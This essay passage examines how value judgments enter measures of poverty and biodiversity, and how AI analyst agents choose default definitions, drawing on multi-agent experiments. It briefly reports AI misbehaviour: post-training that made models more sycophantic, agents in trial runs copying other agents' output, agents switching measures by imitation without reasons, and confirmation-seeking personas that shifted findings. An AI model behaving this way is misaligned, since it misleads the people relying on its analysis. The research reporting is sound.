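The Bank takes its line from national ones partly to avoid telling countries what poverty is. In 2016, a commission chaired by the economist Anthony Atkinson advised it to keep the line unchanged until 2030 and to add a second measure based directly on the cost of basic needs. Michailis Moatsos, who studies global poverty, discusses the Bank's response in The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025). The Bank declined to add the second measure, partly because it didn't want to be "paternalistic and disrespectful" to countries with their own definitions. In Alexandrova's terms, the Bank was trying to avoid imposition.

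Moatsos thinks the Bank's method overrides countries' definitions anyway, because it applies the median country's line to everyone. He illustrates this with the European Union, where researchers have worked out what a comparable standard of living costs in each member state. Replacing the separate national lines with the median, $21.82 a day, lowers the number of people counted as poor by 82 percent in Finland and raises it by 56 percent in Romania.

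The national lines behind the $3.00 figure are much less comparable than the European ones. They run from about $1.50 to $5, with one cluster near $2.00 and another near $3.40. A median between two clusters can jump when only a few countries revise their lines, which may be part of what happened in 2025.

The World Bank partly agrees with its critics. Three of its directors write in *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty* that people should use the global lines only to compare countries, and should use the national line to study a single country. Moatsos's European example suggests that comparisons between countries have problems too. His proposal would make them fairer, but somebody would have to write the common list of basic needs, and a country could reasonably object to what was on it. The advantage of a list is that the country could see which items it disagreed with.

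### Adding up the poor

Once researchers have a line, the simplest way to aggregate is to count the people below it. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a more general formula in 1984:

P_α = (1/N) Σ [(z − y_i)/z]^α

Here N is the number of people in the whole population, z is the poverty line and y_i is the income of person i. The sum covers only the poor. The part in square brackets is a poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the line, so with a line of $3.00, someone on $1.50 has a shortfall of 0.5. The researcher chooses α, which determines how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one.

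If α is 0, every shortfall counts as 1, and the formula gives the share of people who are poor, called the headcount ratio. If α is 1, it gives the poverty gap, the average shortfall across the population, with everyone who isn't poor counting as zero. If α is 2, it squares each shortfall before averaging, so the poorest people dominate the result. Someone on $1.00 and someone on $2.90 count equally when α is 0, but the poorer person counts 20 times as much when α is 1 and 400 times as much when α is 2.

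Take two towns of five people each, with a line of $3.00.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily incomes ($) | 2.90, 2.90, 2.90, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| Headcount ratio (α = 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Poverty gap (α = 1) | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Squared gap (α = 2) | 0.0007 | 0.18 |

Town A is poorer by the headcount, and Town B is much poorer by the other two measures. The income figures are correct, and the poverty line is the same for both towns. To say which town is poorer, one has to decide whether it is worse for three people to be just below the line or for two people to be destitute.

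Most people would probably say that Town B is worse off, but governments often set targets for the headcount. Thirty cents a day would lift everyone in Town A to the line and reduce its headcount to zero, but the same money would not change the headcount in Town B. A minister who has to report progress by next year has a good reason to spend the money in Town A.

The headcount can fall even when the poorest lose money. Suppose someone takes ten cents a day from a person on $1.00 and gives it to a person on $2.90. The headcount falls, because the second person has reached $3.00. The poverty gap stays the same, because one shortfall grew by as much as the other shrank, and the squared gap rises. Sen made this sort of objection to the headcount in 1976, and few people, if any, would defend the transfer as a way of reducing poverty. But the objection doesn't settle how large α should be. Squaring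 is a convenient choice, and someone who cared even more about the very poorest could use 3 or 4.

All of these measures leave out how much people above the line have. The Bank's newer Prosperity Gap includes it by averaging the number of times each person's income would have to be multiplied to reach a much higher standard, now $28 a day. Someone on $1 a day counts as 28, and someone on $14 counts as 2. The Bank's 2026 report finds that the global gap halved between 1990 and 2013 and has narrowed by barely 1 percent a year since.

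### Counting deprivations

Income doesn't show whether a family has a toilet or a child in school. Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method for counting several deprivations at once. It works as follows:

1. Choose the indicators, and a cut-off for each, such as whether anyone in the household has completed six years of school.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
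3. Add up the weights of the things each person lacks. This is her deprivation score.
4. Count her as poor if her score reaches an overall cut-off.

The index is then

M0 = H × A,

where H is the share of people who are poor and A is the average deprivation score among them. If 40 percent of people are poor and on average they lack half of the weighted items, M0 is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If a poor person then loses her electricity, H stays the same, but A goes up and so does M0. The headcount alone would have missed this.

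The best-known use of the method is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the UN Development Programme publishes with a research centre at Oxford. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight. Health and education have two indicators each, worth one-sixth apiece, and living standards has six, worth one-eighteenth apiece. People count as poor if their score is at least one-third. The designers chose equal weights because they judged the three areas to be about equally important, and set the cut-off so that someone lacking everything in one area would count as poor. They did not derive the weights or the cut-off from the data. The World Bank's index also has three areas, but money replaces health.

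The choice of weights can greatly change the measured poverty rate. Imagine that half of the people in one village lack both health items and nothing else, while half of the people in another lack all six living-standards items and nothing else. If the three areas are weighted equally, everyone affected scores one-third, so the villages are equally poor. If health instead gets half of the weight and the other two areas get a quarter each, the affected people in the first village score one-half, but those in the second score only one-quarter, which is below the cut-off. The second village's measured poverty rate falls from 50 percent to zero, even though nobody's living conditions there have improved.

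Martin Ravallion, a former World Bank economist, objected that an index of this kind hides such trade-offs. A child's death in the household counts for one-sixth, as much as lacking electricity, clean drinking water and adequate sanitation combined. Few readers of a country's score know that they are accepting this weighting, and many would reject it if they did. Ravallion preferred to publish the indicators side by side, as a dashboard, and let people weigh them.

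Defenders of the index reply that a dashboard also leaves something out, namely whether the same people have several deprivations at once. Suppose that half of a town lacks clean water and half lacks schooling. These may be the same people, or each half may lack only one. The dashboard is identical in both cases, but an index that counts people as poor only if they lack both gives a poverty rate of 50 percent in the first case and zero in the second. This is a good reason to look at how deprivations overlap within households, but it doesn't support any particular choice of weights. With two indicators, one could publish a table of the overlaps, but ten indicators have 1,024 possible combinations, so some summary is unavoidable.

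Defenders of the index can also point out that income measures use prices as weights. Adding a family's spending on rice to its spending on kerosene treats a dollar of each as equally important. Prices at least reflect buyers' choices, though buyers with more money influence them more, and a child's life has no market price. The best compromise is probably to publish the index along with its components and check whether other weights would change the ranking. The index's designers do both, but news reports usually carry only the ranking.

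### Lines that come with the data

An AI analyst often gets data in which someone has already set the poverty line. The cases below are worked examples, not experiments on language models.

The World Bank's *Poverty* page offers data series such as "Poverty headcount ratio at $3.00 a day (2021 PPP)". (PPP, or purchasing power parity, is the price adjustment behind international dollars.) An agent that downloads this series has accepted an absolute line, the median standard of 23 poor countries, and α = 0. If a user asks whether world poverty has fallen since 1990, an agent that makes no mistakes in its analysis will say that it has fallen a great deal if it uses this series, but that it has hardly changed if its file contains only the number of people below $8.30 a day.

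The name of the series includes the poverty line, but the code that programs use to request it doesn't. That code ends in "DDAY", for "dollar a day", and has stayed the same while the line moved from $1.90 to $2.15 to $3.00. An agent that reruns an unchanged script from 2024 will get figures based on a different definition of poverty. New data can also change the count while the line stays the same. The World Bank (2026) reported in March that a new survey from Pakistan had added 21 million people to the count for its region.

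The choice of line also affects results for single countries. Between 2011–12 and 2022–23, the number of poor people in India fell by about 172 million at the old line and about 269 million at the new one, based on the same two surveys. The Bank advises using the national line instead of either of these to study a country like India, but the file an agent is most likely to have doesn't include it.

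An agent with access to the underlying data could report the trend at a dozen lines almost as easily as at one, because the Bank's online Poverty and Inequality Platform lets users set their own line and still offers the older series. That isn't possible if the user supplies a household survey in which an earlier researcher has replaced each income with a column headed "poor", containing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The column would read 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 for Town A and 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for Town B. Any calculation based on it would make Town A the poorer one, and nothing in the file would show that two people in Town B live on a dollar a day.

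A test of an agent's default way of measuring poverty would have to provide incomes without specifying a poverty line. Researchers could give the agent household spending for several countries, ask which is poorest, and record both the line it drew and how it added people up.

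## Combining species into an index: biodiversity

Ecologists who reduce a list of species to a single figure must decide how much weight to give each species, as economists measuring poverty must decide how much weight to give each poor person's shortfall. Walter Rosen of the US National Research Council coined the word for what these ecologists measure, "biodiversity", in 1985 while planning the 1986 Washington forum on biological diversity.

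### Variety and the reasons to protect it

Conservation biology took shape at about the same time, and its founders called it a "crisis discipline". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* notes that many people have compared the field to medicine, since doctors work for patients' well-being and conservation biologists work to conserve biodiversity. One founder, Michael Soulé, listed "diversity of organisms is good" among the field's basic assumptions. The governments that signed the UN's 1992 biodiversity convention made a similar commitment. Its preamble mentions "the intrinsic value of biological diversity" alongside its economic, scientific and aesthetic value, according to the Encyclopedia's *Supplement to Environmental Ethics*.

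"Biodiversity" is a thick concept because it describes variety and also implies that the variety is worth protecting. "Intensive farming reduces biodiversity" is a mixed claim, because somebody had to decide which kinds of variety matter. "This field has twelve species of beetle" is much closer to a plain count. But the count still depends on a species concept, and Frankham and colleagues chose theirs partly for its usefulness to conservation.

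In *Biodiversity and Systematic Conservation Planning for the Twenty-first Century*, Sarkar (2014) argues that biodiversity began as a normative concept and remains one. An earlier argument of his, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why. If biodiversity includes variety at every level from genes to ecosystems, it "becomes all of biology". Nobody can protect all of biology, so people have to select the parts they have reason to value. For example, drug-resistant bacteria in a hospital add to the variety of life, but conservationists don't try to protect them.

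Biologists have many reasons to measure variety, and anyone can apply a formula to the bacteria in a gut without valuing them. This is Nagel's point about anemia again. But a biologist who reports the result as "biodiversity" will usually lead readers to think that more of it is better.

Santana (2014) argues in *Save the planet* that conservation should drop the concept of biodiversity. Some philosophers defend it as a bundle of distinct properties that tend to go together, such as the number of species and the genetic variety within them. Santana replies that the correlations are too weak to justify measuring the properties as a bundle. He also argues that much of what people value in nature isn't diversity. For example, a redwood forest may have few species of tree, and adding more wouldn't improve it.

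Burch-Brown and Archer's *In defence of biodiversity* (2017) argues that biodiversity can be one source of value among many, so a conservationist can protect the redwoods for their age and grandeur and a reef for its variety. It also argues that ecologists need the concept to explain how ecosystems work. *A Defence of Biodiversity as the Goal of Conservation Biology* goes further, arguing that biodiversity is an excellent guide to what conservationists ought to do.

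Burch-Brown and Archer seem right that a concept can be worth keeping even if it leaves out some of what people value. Their argument from explanation is weaker. If an ecologist finds that plots with more plant species produce more hay, the number of species explains the difference, and the word "biodiversity" adds nothing. Santana's complaint about correlations also matters for measurement, because a single index is a good summary only if the things it summarises rise and fall together.

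### How much a rare species counts

Suppose everyone agrees to consider only species and how common each one is. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill published a formula that covers the usual ways of combining them:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p_i is the proportion of all individuals that belong to species i, and the researcher chooses q. The result, called a Hill number, is an "effective number of species". A place with a Hill number of 5 is as diverse as one with five equally common species. At q = 1 the exponent would divide by zero, so ecologists use the value the formula approaches as q nears 1, which is e^(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

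Raising q makes rare species count for less. If q is 0, every p_i^q equals 1, so the formula gives the number of species. If q is 2, the formula squares each proportion, so a species with 1 percent of the individuals adds only 0.0001 to the sum.

Two older indices are closely related to Hill numbers. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), which uses both to compare the grammar of texts, gives the Shannon index as −Σ p_i ln p_i and the Simpson index as 1 − Σ p_i². The Simpson index is the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to different species. D_1 is *e* raised to the power of the Shannon index, and D_2 is 1 divided by Σ p_i².

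Now take two meadows.

| | Meadow A | Meadow B |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | One species at 91%, nine at 1% each | Five species at 20% each |
| D_0 | 10 | 5 |
| D_1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| D_2 | 1.2 | 5 |

For Meadow A at q = 2, the squares add up to 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829, and 1/0.829 is about 1.2. Meadow A is twice as diverse as Meadow B by species count, but much less diverse at q = 1 or q = 2. The ranking reverses when q is about a third.

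The choice of q also changes how severe a loss appears. If all nine rare species disappear from Meadow A, its diversity falls by 90 percent at q = 0 but by only 17 percent at q = 2. Or suppose the meadow has 1,000 plants, and a disease kills 900 of the 910 that belong to the common species. Ten plants of each species remain, so the Hill number is 10 for every q. At q = 2, diversity has risen more than eightfold, although nine-tenths of the plants are dead.

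Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinctions has a reason to choose a low q. Someone who cares about how the meadow works from day to day may prefer a higher one, because the common plants do most of the growing and feed most of the insects. A practical reason to avoid q = 0 is that surveys miss rare species, and longer searches find more of them. This measurement problem doesn't show that rare species matter less.

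Ecologists can plot D_q for a range of values of q, but the curve still treats all species as equally different from one another. Five species of grass count the same as a grass, an orchid, a fern, a moss and an oak. Other formulas, such as Rao's quadratic entropy, account for how different the species are, but someone has to decide which differences to include.

### Falling populations and steady species counts

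The best-known measure of the state of the world's wildlife is the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) compiles with the conservation charity WWF. Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. On average, these populations shrank by 73 percent between 1970 and 2022, or about 2.5 percent a year. Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) reports declines of 85 percent in fresh water, 69 percent on land and 59 percent at sea.

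Studies that count species in particular places over time have found much less change. In 2013 Mark Vellend and colleagues combined repeat surveys of more than 16,000 vegetation plots. The average change in the number of plant species was indistinguishable from zero. In 2014 Maria Dornelas and colleagues analysed 100 time series from around the world, covering animals as well as plants, and found no systematic loss of local diversity either. But the mix of species in these places had changed more than chance would explain.

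A reader could conclude from these findings both that biodiversity has collapsed and that it has hardly changed, largely because the studies measured different things. The Living Planet Index tracks the size of vertebrate populations, while the other studies mostly tracked the number of species. For example, a pond that loses 90 percent of its frogs may still have every species of frog it had before.

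Scale explains more of the difference. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of language models that borrows ecologists' methods, illustrates this with two forests that each contain the same 50 species. In one forest, every small plot contains all 50. In the other, each plot contains a single species, which varies from plot to plot. The forests have the same total diversity (gamma), but differ in the diversity within each plot (alpha) and between plots (beta).

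Local counts measure only alpha diversity, which can stay the same while the total falls. Ten islands that each have five bird species found nowhere else have 50 species in all. If every island loses one of its own species and gains the house sparrow, each still has five, but the total drops to 41.

The choice of places to study matters too. Botanists tend to return to a plot only if it still has vegetation, so a meadow that has become a car park drops out of the data. François Keck and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by comparing places under human pressure with similar unaffected ones. The affected places had almost 20 percent fewer species on average. The Living Planet Index also has sampling problems, since it covers only monitored populations.

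The index averages proportional changes, which makes it very sensitive to small populations. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 5 while another grows from 10,000 to 12,000. The first is now 0.05 times its old size and the second 1.2 times. The geometric mean, which the index uses, is √(0.05 × 1.2), or about 0.24. The index would therefore show a fall of about 76 percent, although the total number of animals rose by 19 percent. WWF (2024) explains that the index doesn't show how many animals the world has lost, and Scripps News reports that about half of the monitored populations are stable or growing.

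Brian Leung and colleagues showed in 2020 that less than 3 percent of the populations accounted for the decline reported in an earlier edition. Without them, the average trend was upward. This makes "the average population" a misleading phrase, but it doesn't make the decline unreal, because crashing populations are the ones conservationists most want to know about. Falko Buschke and colleagues found a more technical fault in 2021. In their simulations, random fluctuations lowered the index even when populations were stable overall. WWF's 2024 edition reported a 73 percent decline, with a margin of error from 67 to 78 percent, but that range doesn't cover the choice of what to average.

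Better data and statistics could settle all of that, but people could still disagree about value. In a species count, the sparrow's arrival makes up for the loss of a bird that lived nowhere else, which most conservationists would reject. In the Living Planet Index, halving a population of 50 toads counts the same as halving a population of a million starlings. That is reasonable if one cares about keeping each population going, but less so if one cares about how many animals there are or how many insects they eat.

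Andrew Terry of ZSL told reporters that this year's additional data "reinforces our confidence in the continued decline in biodiversity". Falling vertebrate populations are a good reason to worry, but they are not the same as falling diversity. In the diseased Meadow A, an index that averaged proportional changes would fall by 36 percent, while the number of species stayed at ten and D_2 rose eightfold.

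### Which species language models favour

*Some Insects Are More Equal Than Others* (Moser, Krogmann and Wanke, 2025) comes closest to testing what language models value in nature. Ten chatbots were asked to rate bees, wasps, butterflies, moths, flies and mosquitoes from −5 to +5, and to name ten insects that conservation must take into account. They rated bees and butterflies positively and wasps, flies and mosquitoes negatively. *Why does artificial intelligence dislike wasps?* (Moser, 2025) adds that they most often named butterflies and bees as priorities, followed by dragonflies, ants and beetles, and that they favoured North American species. They used "bees" mostly to refer to honeybees, which leaves out the many wild species.

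*AI in Biodiversity Education* (de Pedro Noriega, Bobo-Pinilla and colleagues, 2025) compared three chatbots' lists of endangered species with two standards. The figures below are percentages of each list. The Red List is the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of species and their risk of extinction.

| Group | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini | Random picks from the Red List | Estimated share of all endangered species |
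|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 43.3 | 53.1 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Birds | 15.0 | 15.3 | 20.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Insects | 5.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 36.4 |
| Plants | 6.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 63.3 | 29.6 |

DeepSeek's share of mammals is inflated because more than half of one of its lists consists of foxes, many of them repeats. But all three chatbots greatly over-represented mammals by either standard. Whether they neglected insects depends on the standard. GPT-4.5 named as many insects as the random picks contained, but far fewer than the estimate for all endangered species would suggest. The standards presumably differ because biologists have assessed so few insects. Both assume that every species should have an equal chance of being listed, which is a value judgment, though a fairly natural one.

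People have similar preferences. Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many*, a summary of research on conservation funding, reports that invertebrates, fungi and plants together receive less than 14 percent of the money. The chatbots may well have learned their priorities from what people write about and pay for.

Models are also more accurate about some groups than others. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, tested five models on 21,955 species. The models placed species in the right taxonomic group 94.9 percent of the time but gave the correct Red List category only 27.2 percent of the time. Always naming the most common category would have scored 32.2 percent. The models gave the correct category for 50.8 percent of mammals, 33.5 percent of amphibians and 19.3 percent of plants. Across all the tasks, though, a species' broad group explained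 only about 2 percent of the variation in accuracy. The study tested factual accuracy, and a model could often be wrong about fungi and still give them equal weight in an index. Newer models have since replaced those tested in all three studies.

No study appears to have recorded which index an AI analyst uses when given a table of species counts and asked which place is more diverse. The software's default may often determine the choice. The diversity function in vegan, a widely used R package, calculates the Shannon index unless the user specifies another. An agent that accepted this default would get 0.50 for Meadow A and 1.61 for Meadow B, and would report that Meadow B was more diverse, although it has half as many species.

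## Which definitions AI analysts choose by default

An agent that reports the Shannon index because the R package vegan calculates it by default has taken its definition of diversity from the people who wrote the package. Default definitions can also come from the most common measure in the literature, the columns in the dataset, preferences the model acquired in training, its developer's guidelines, or the wording of the user's request. Someone who wants to change a default needs to know where it came from. For example, switching to another model won't help if an agent measures well-being by life satisfaction because the file has no other suitable column, and a file with more measures may not help if the agent chose life satisfaction because of its training.

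### Where a default can come from

Language models learn from published text, so the simplest guess is that an agent uses the measure researchers have used most. In studies of income and well-being, that would be people's evaluations of their lives. Researchers could test this by checking whether agents choose measures in proportions similar to those in published papers. A match would be weak evidence, because survey files also tend to contain the most popular measures, and agents might choose them only because they are available.

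A better test would be to give agents the same invented incomes twice, labelled once as Portuguese and once as Zambian, and ask how many people are poor. Economists usually draw a relative poverty line in Europe and an absolute one in low-income countries. An agent that used a relative line for Portugal and an absolute one for Zambia would be following those customs, since the incomes were the same.

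*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on AI and measurement in economics, argues that AI makes it easy to produce operationalizations but can't determine which one answers a researcher's question. It also holds that the validity of a measure is largely settled where the construct is well established. That may be true of many economic quantities, but it is a risky rule for thick concepts. The headcount ratio is as well established as any measure of poverty, yet it counts someone living on $1.00 a day the same as someone living on $2.90.

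The dataset limits an agent to certain measures and makes some of them easier to use than others. To test how much convenience matters, researchers could prepare two versions of a health survey. In one, the agent would have a BMI column but would have to work out clinical obesity from other columns. In the second, it would have a clinical-obesity column but would have to calculate BMI from height and weight. If agents used whichever column was ready, they would be taking their definition of obesity from the person who prepared the file.

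Some evidence suggests that agents favor convenient data. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five consecutive runs in which people set only a broad research area and agents chose the question. The agents concentrated on a small set of public, well-documented resources. They were choosing what to study, not how to define it, but an agent choosing a definition has the same practical reason to prefer a well-documented measure.

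Preferences can also come from post-training, in which a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to give the kind of answers people want. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, studied side effects of this training. They used existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each of 15 values, such as honesty or empathy, they selected the pairs in which only one answer expressed the value and trained eight open models to favour that answer. Training a model on one value also led it to express others, including some that contrast with the first. Every value they tried made the models more validating and sycophantic.

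So a developer who only wanted an empathetic assistant might also change how it measures well-being. Arora and colleagues didn't test this, because they examined essays and answers to questions, not data analyses. But they compared versions of the same model at different stages of training, which is the right way to look for the influence of post-training. Researchers could show each version the same list of survey columns and ask which column measures well-being. If the version without post-training already picks life satisfaction, the preference didn't come from post-training. This comparison could only cover the choice of column, because a model without post-training can rarely carry out a whole analysis.

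Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as in Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. They ask for traits such as honesty, privacy and neutrality. None of these traits determines which poverty line an agent should use, but they could still affect its choice. An agent that tries to be neutral might report several poverty rates, or it might use the official line because that looks least like taking sides.

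The influence of guidelines is hard to isolate because developers apply them partly through post-training. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model on guidelines that differ in a single passage, but usually only the developer can do this. Outsiders can compare the models released before and after a change to the guidelines, but developers change many other things between releases.

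The user's prompt is the easiest source to test, since anyone can change one sentence and run the agent again. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked Claude to build a set of rigged tasks to test AI models for emotional instability. They gave Claude no reason for the research, a safety reason (a distressed model might abandon its work), or a welfare reason (such states might matter for the model's own welfare). They never suggested that the experiment itself could do harm. When one sentence in the prompt gave the welfare reason, Claude more often added protections, such as a way for the tested model to leave. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, changing one sentence moved the agents from computer science to societal problems. Neither experiment tested a choice of definition, but by analogy, a user who mentions that she works for a mental-health charity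 might get a different measure of well-being from one who mentions the finance ministry.

These sources often favor the same definition, which complicates any test of their influence. Survey designers ask about life satisfaction partly because the literature uses it, and models are trained on that literature. If an agent would choose the life-satisfaction column either because it is convenient or because the literature uses that measure, removing one reason won't change the choice, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the reason had no influence. She would have to weaken both at once, for instance by using a file in which the question about feelings is the convenient one and asking about a subject that researchers usually study through feelings.

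### Do a model's values predict its measures?

Many researchers have studied what values language models express. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They placed both on the same ten dimensions, such as achievement, tradition and self-direction. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, and most were further from the country they most resembled than any two countries were from each other. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) made three models choose between two options in each of 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

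If preferences like these affected research, a model choosing how to measure well-being might consider personal growth and achievement before friendships. This prediction could be tested, but neither team did so. One reason to doubt it is that advice and analysis are different tasks. A person asking for help choosing between a career and a friend describes an obvious conflict of values, while a survey file with 200 columns looks like a technical problem.

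*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct reason for doubt. The researchers gave four models the same value conflicts both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with software tools. The same model, such as GPT-5.4, showed very different priorities when it acted as an agent than when it answered questions. A survey of a chat model may therefore be a poor guide to the priorities of an agent that runs on it.

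Dong and colleagues then tested 14 models as agents on 4,335 tasks. Each task set two values against each other without mentioning the conflict, and another model scored the agent's actions using criteria that psychologists had checked. The agents resembled one another a good deal. On one list of moral values, for example, either care or loyalty came first for 11 of the 14. But their priorities shifted with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and shifted more when the researchers added "skills", which are packaged instructions for an agent. So a company that builds a research tool on someone else's model may also influence its defaults. The tasks tested conflicts between values, not choices of definition, so the results don't show how an agent picks a research measure.

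### 150 agents and one market

The largest experiment in which agents chose their own measures comes from finance. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running the larger Opus 4.6, trading data from 2015 to 2024 on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each agent worked alone on six hypotheses about how the market had changed over that period. Gao and Xiao named the concepts to study, such as "market efficiency" and "trading volume", and told the agents to propose a measure for each and briefly justify it.

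The experiment therefore tested which definitions AI analysts choose by default, but not for value-laden concepts. Trading volume is descriptive. So is "efficiency" here, although the word sounds like praise, because it means only that past price changes don't help predict the next one.

A fork is a point where an analyst has two or more defensible options. For each hypothesis, Gao and Xiao looked for the fork that accounted for the most variance in the agents' estimates. The spread in the table is the range of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points a year.

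| Hypothesis about | Median change per year (%) | Spread | Most important fork | Variance it explains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17 |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88 |
| Realized spread (what traders earn from that gap) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14 |
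| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95 |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21 |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62 |

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that measured it in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1 percent a year, while agents that measured it in shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent. Both groups were right, because the fund's price rose over the decade, so the dollar value of trades could grow even as fewer shares changed hands. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader could not tell from the significance tests that the answer depended on the choice of unit. Among agents that chose the same unit, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most a quarter of a percentage point.

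For market efficiency, the largest fork explained only 17 percent of the variance, and the choice between families of measures explained 16 percent. But a small technical choice could still reverse the result. Some agents measured autocorrelation, which is how strongly one price change predicts the next. A change from −0.05 to −0.10 is a fall in the signed value but a rise in the absolute value. Agents that used absolute values found a median rise of 1.6 percent a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6 percent.

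The two Claude models had stable and different preferences. Eighty-seven percent of the Sonnet agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare how much prices vary over long and short intervals. Opus agents also used logarithms far more often on three of the six hypotheses. Gao and Xiao found that the two models' estimates were distributed differently for all six. They also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

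This last comparison shows why the spread of agents' estimates is a poor measure of how much a definition matters. Suppose a share *p* of the agents take one side of a fork, and the average estimates on the two sides differ by *d*. The fork then adds

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

to the variance. The two ways of measuring volume differ by 10.7 points. If the 90 Claude agents that didn't count shares all counted dollars, the fork adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 10.7², or about 27. With the Codex split of 34 to 1 and the same gap, it adds about 3. If every agent counted shares it would add nothing, although counting dollars would still reverse the finding. So when a hundred agents agree that poverty has fallen, they may only have the same default poverty line.

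Gao and Xiao also report that the agents explored a narrower range of methods than people do. Their experiment copies one in which 164 teams of finance researchers tested similar hypotheses. In that study, 58 percent of the teams worked with relative changes. None of the 150 agents did, and all of them fitted a straight trend line. Gao and Xiao point out that the instructions may partly explain this, because the instructions called for an average change per year, which suggests a trend line without naming one.

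The agents then revised their work twice. Before the first revision, two AI reviewers criticised each report. Afterwards 42 percent of the agents changed a measure, but their estimates were no closer together. Before the second revision, each agent read the five highest-rated reports. This time the estimates converged, and their spread fell by 80 to 99 percent among agents that moved to the same family of measures. On market efficiency, 71 percent of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratios used in the top reports.

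Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The agents gave no analytical reason for switching. In trial runs, before Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from one another, some also found and copied other agents' output. An agent can therefore treat an example as an instruction. If it finds last year's poverty report in its folder, it may well copy that report's poverty line, whether or not the user wants it to.

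The experiment also allows a rough check on whether surveyed values predict research choices, because Zhang and colleagues included the same two Claude models. Achievement, stimulation and conformity ranked highest for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in a slightly different order, yet the two models made nearly opposite choices about how to measure market efficiency. This is weak evidence that surveyed values don't predict choices of measure. Two models are too few to show a pattern, and Zhang and colleagues matched them to different human types despite the similar rankings. There is also little reason to expect that valuing achievement would affect the choice between autocorrelation and variance ratios. A fair check would use a choice of measure that values could plausibly affect.

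### Experiments that fixed the question in advance

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run 4,946 analyses on three datasets, with one question for each: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI tools make programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. They used four models and five personas, which ranged from one that described the hypothesis as implausible to one that encouraged the agent to hunt for a supporting result. Another AI system audited every run, and 3,303 passed.

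Results differed even among the runs that passed, and in the television study they differed in the direction of the effect. Depending on the dataset, the share of these runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

But these runs cannot show which definition an agent would choose, because Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to be estimated in advance. For the red cards, it was the adjusted difference in the probability of a card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Fixing the quantity made sense because if one agent reports a difference in probabilities and another a ratio of odds, their answers can differ even when they agree about everything else. The auditor also rejected runs that estimated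 a different quantity, so an agent that chose its own would have been excluded from the results. Within that limit, the agents had some freedom in constructing variables, especially in the television study.

The experiment does show that fixing a definition still leaves the agent with many choices. A user who tells an agent to count people below $3.00 a day has settled the main value judgment, but the agent must still decide how to handle households that didn't report their spending and whether to adjust for the lower needs of children. The adjustment for children is partly a judgment about what people need, so it is also part of the definition of poverty.

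In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked the narrower question of whether the same model gives the same analysis twice. They had six models study how often government departments in New Brunswick, Canada, reappoint people to public positions. They ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) ten times, for 480 attempts in total. The instructions specified the outcome (the reappointment rate) and the regression, so this experiment can't reveal a default definition either.

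The results varied even at a temperature of zero, mostly because the models prepared the data differently. They sorted records differently, which changed who counted as a first appointment, and they handled missing organisation names differently. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship between the number of appointments a department made in a year and its reappointment rate, but the estimated slopes varied in size and sign.

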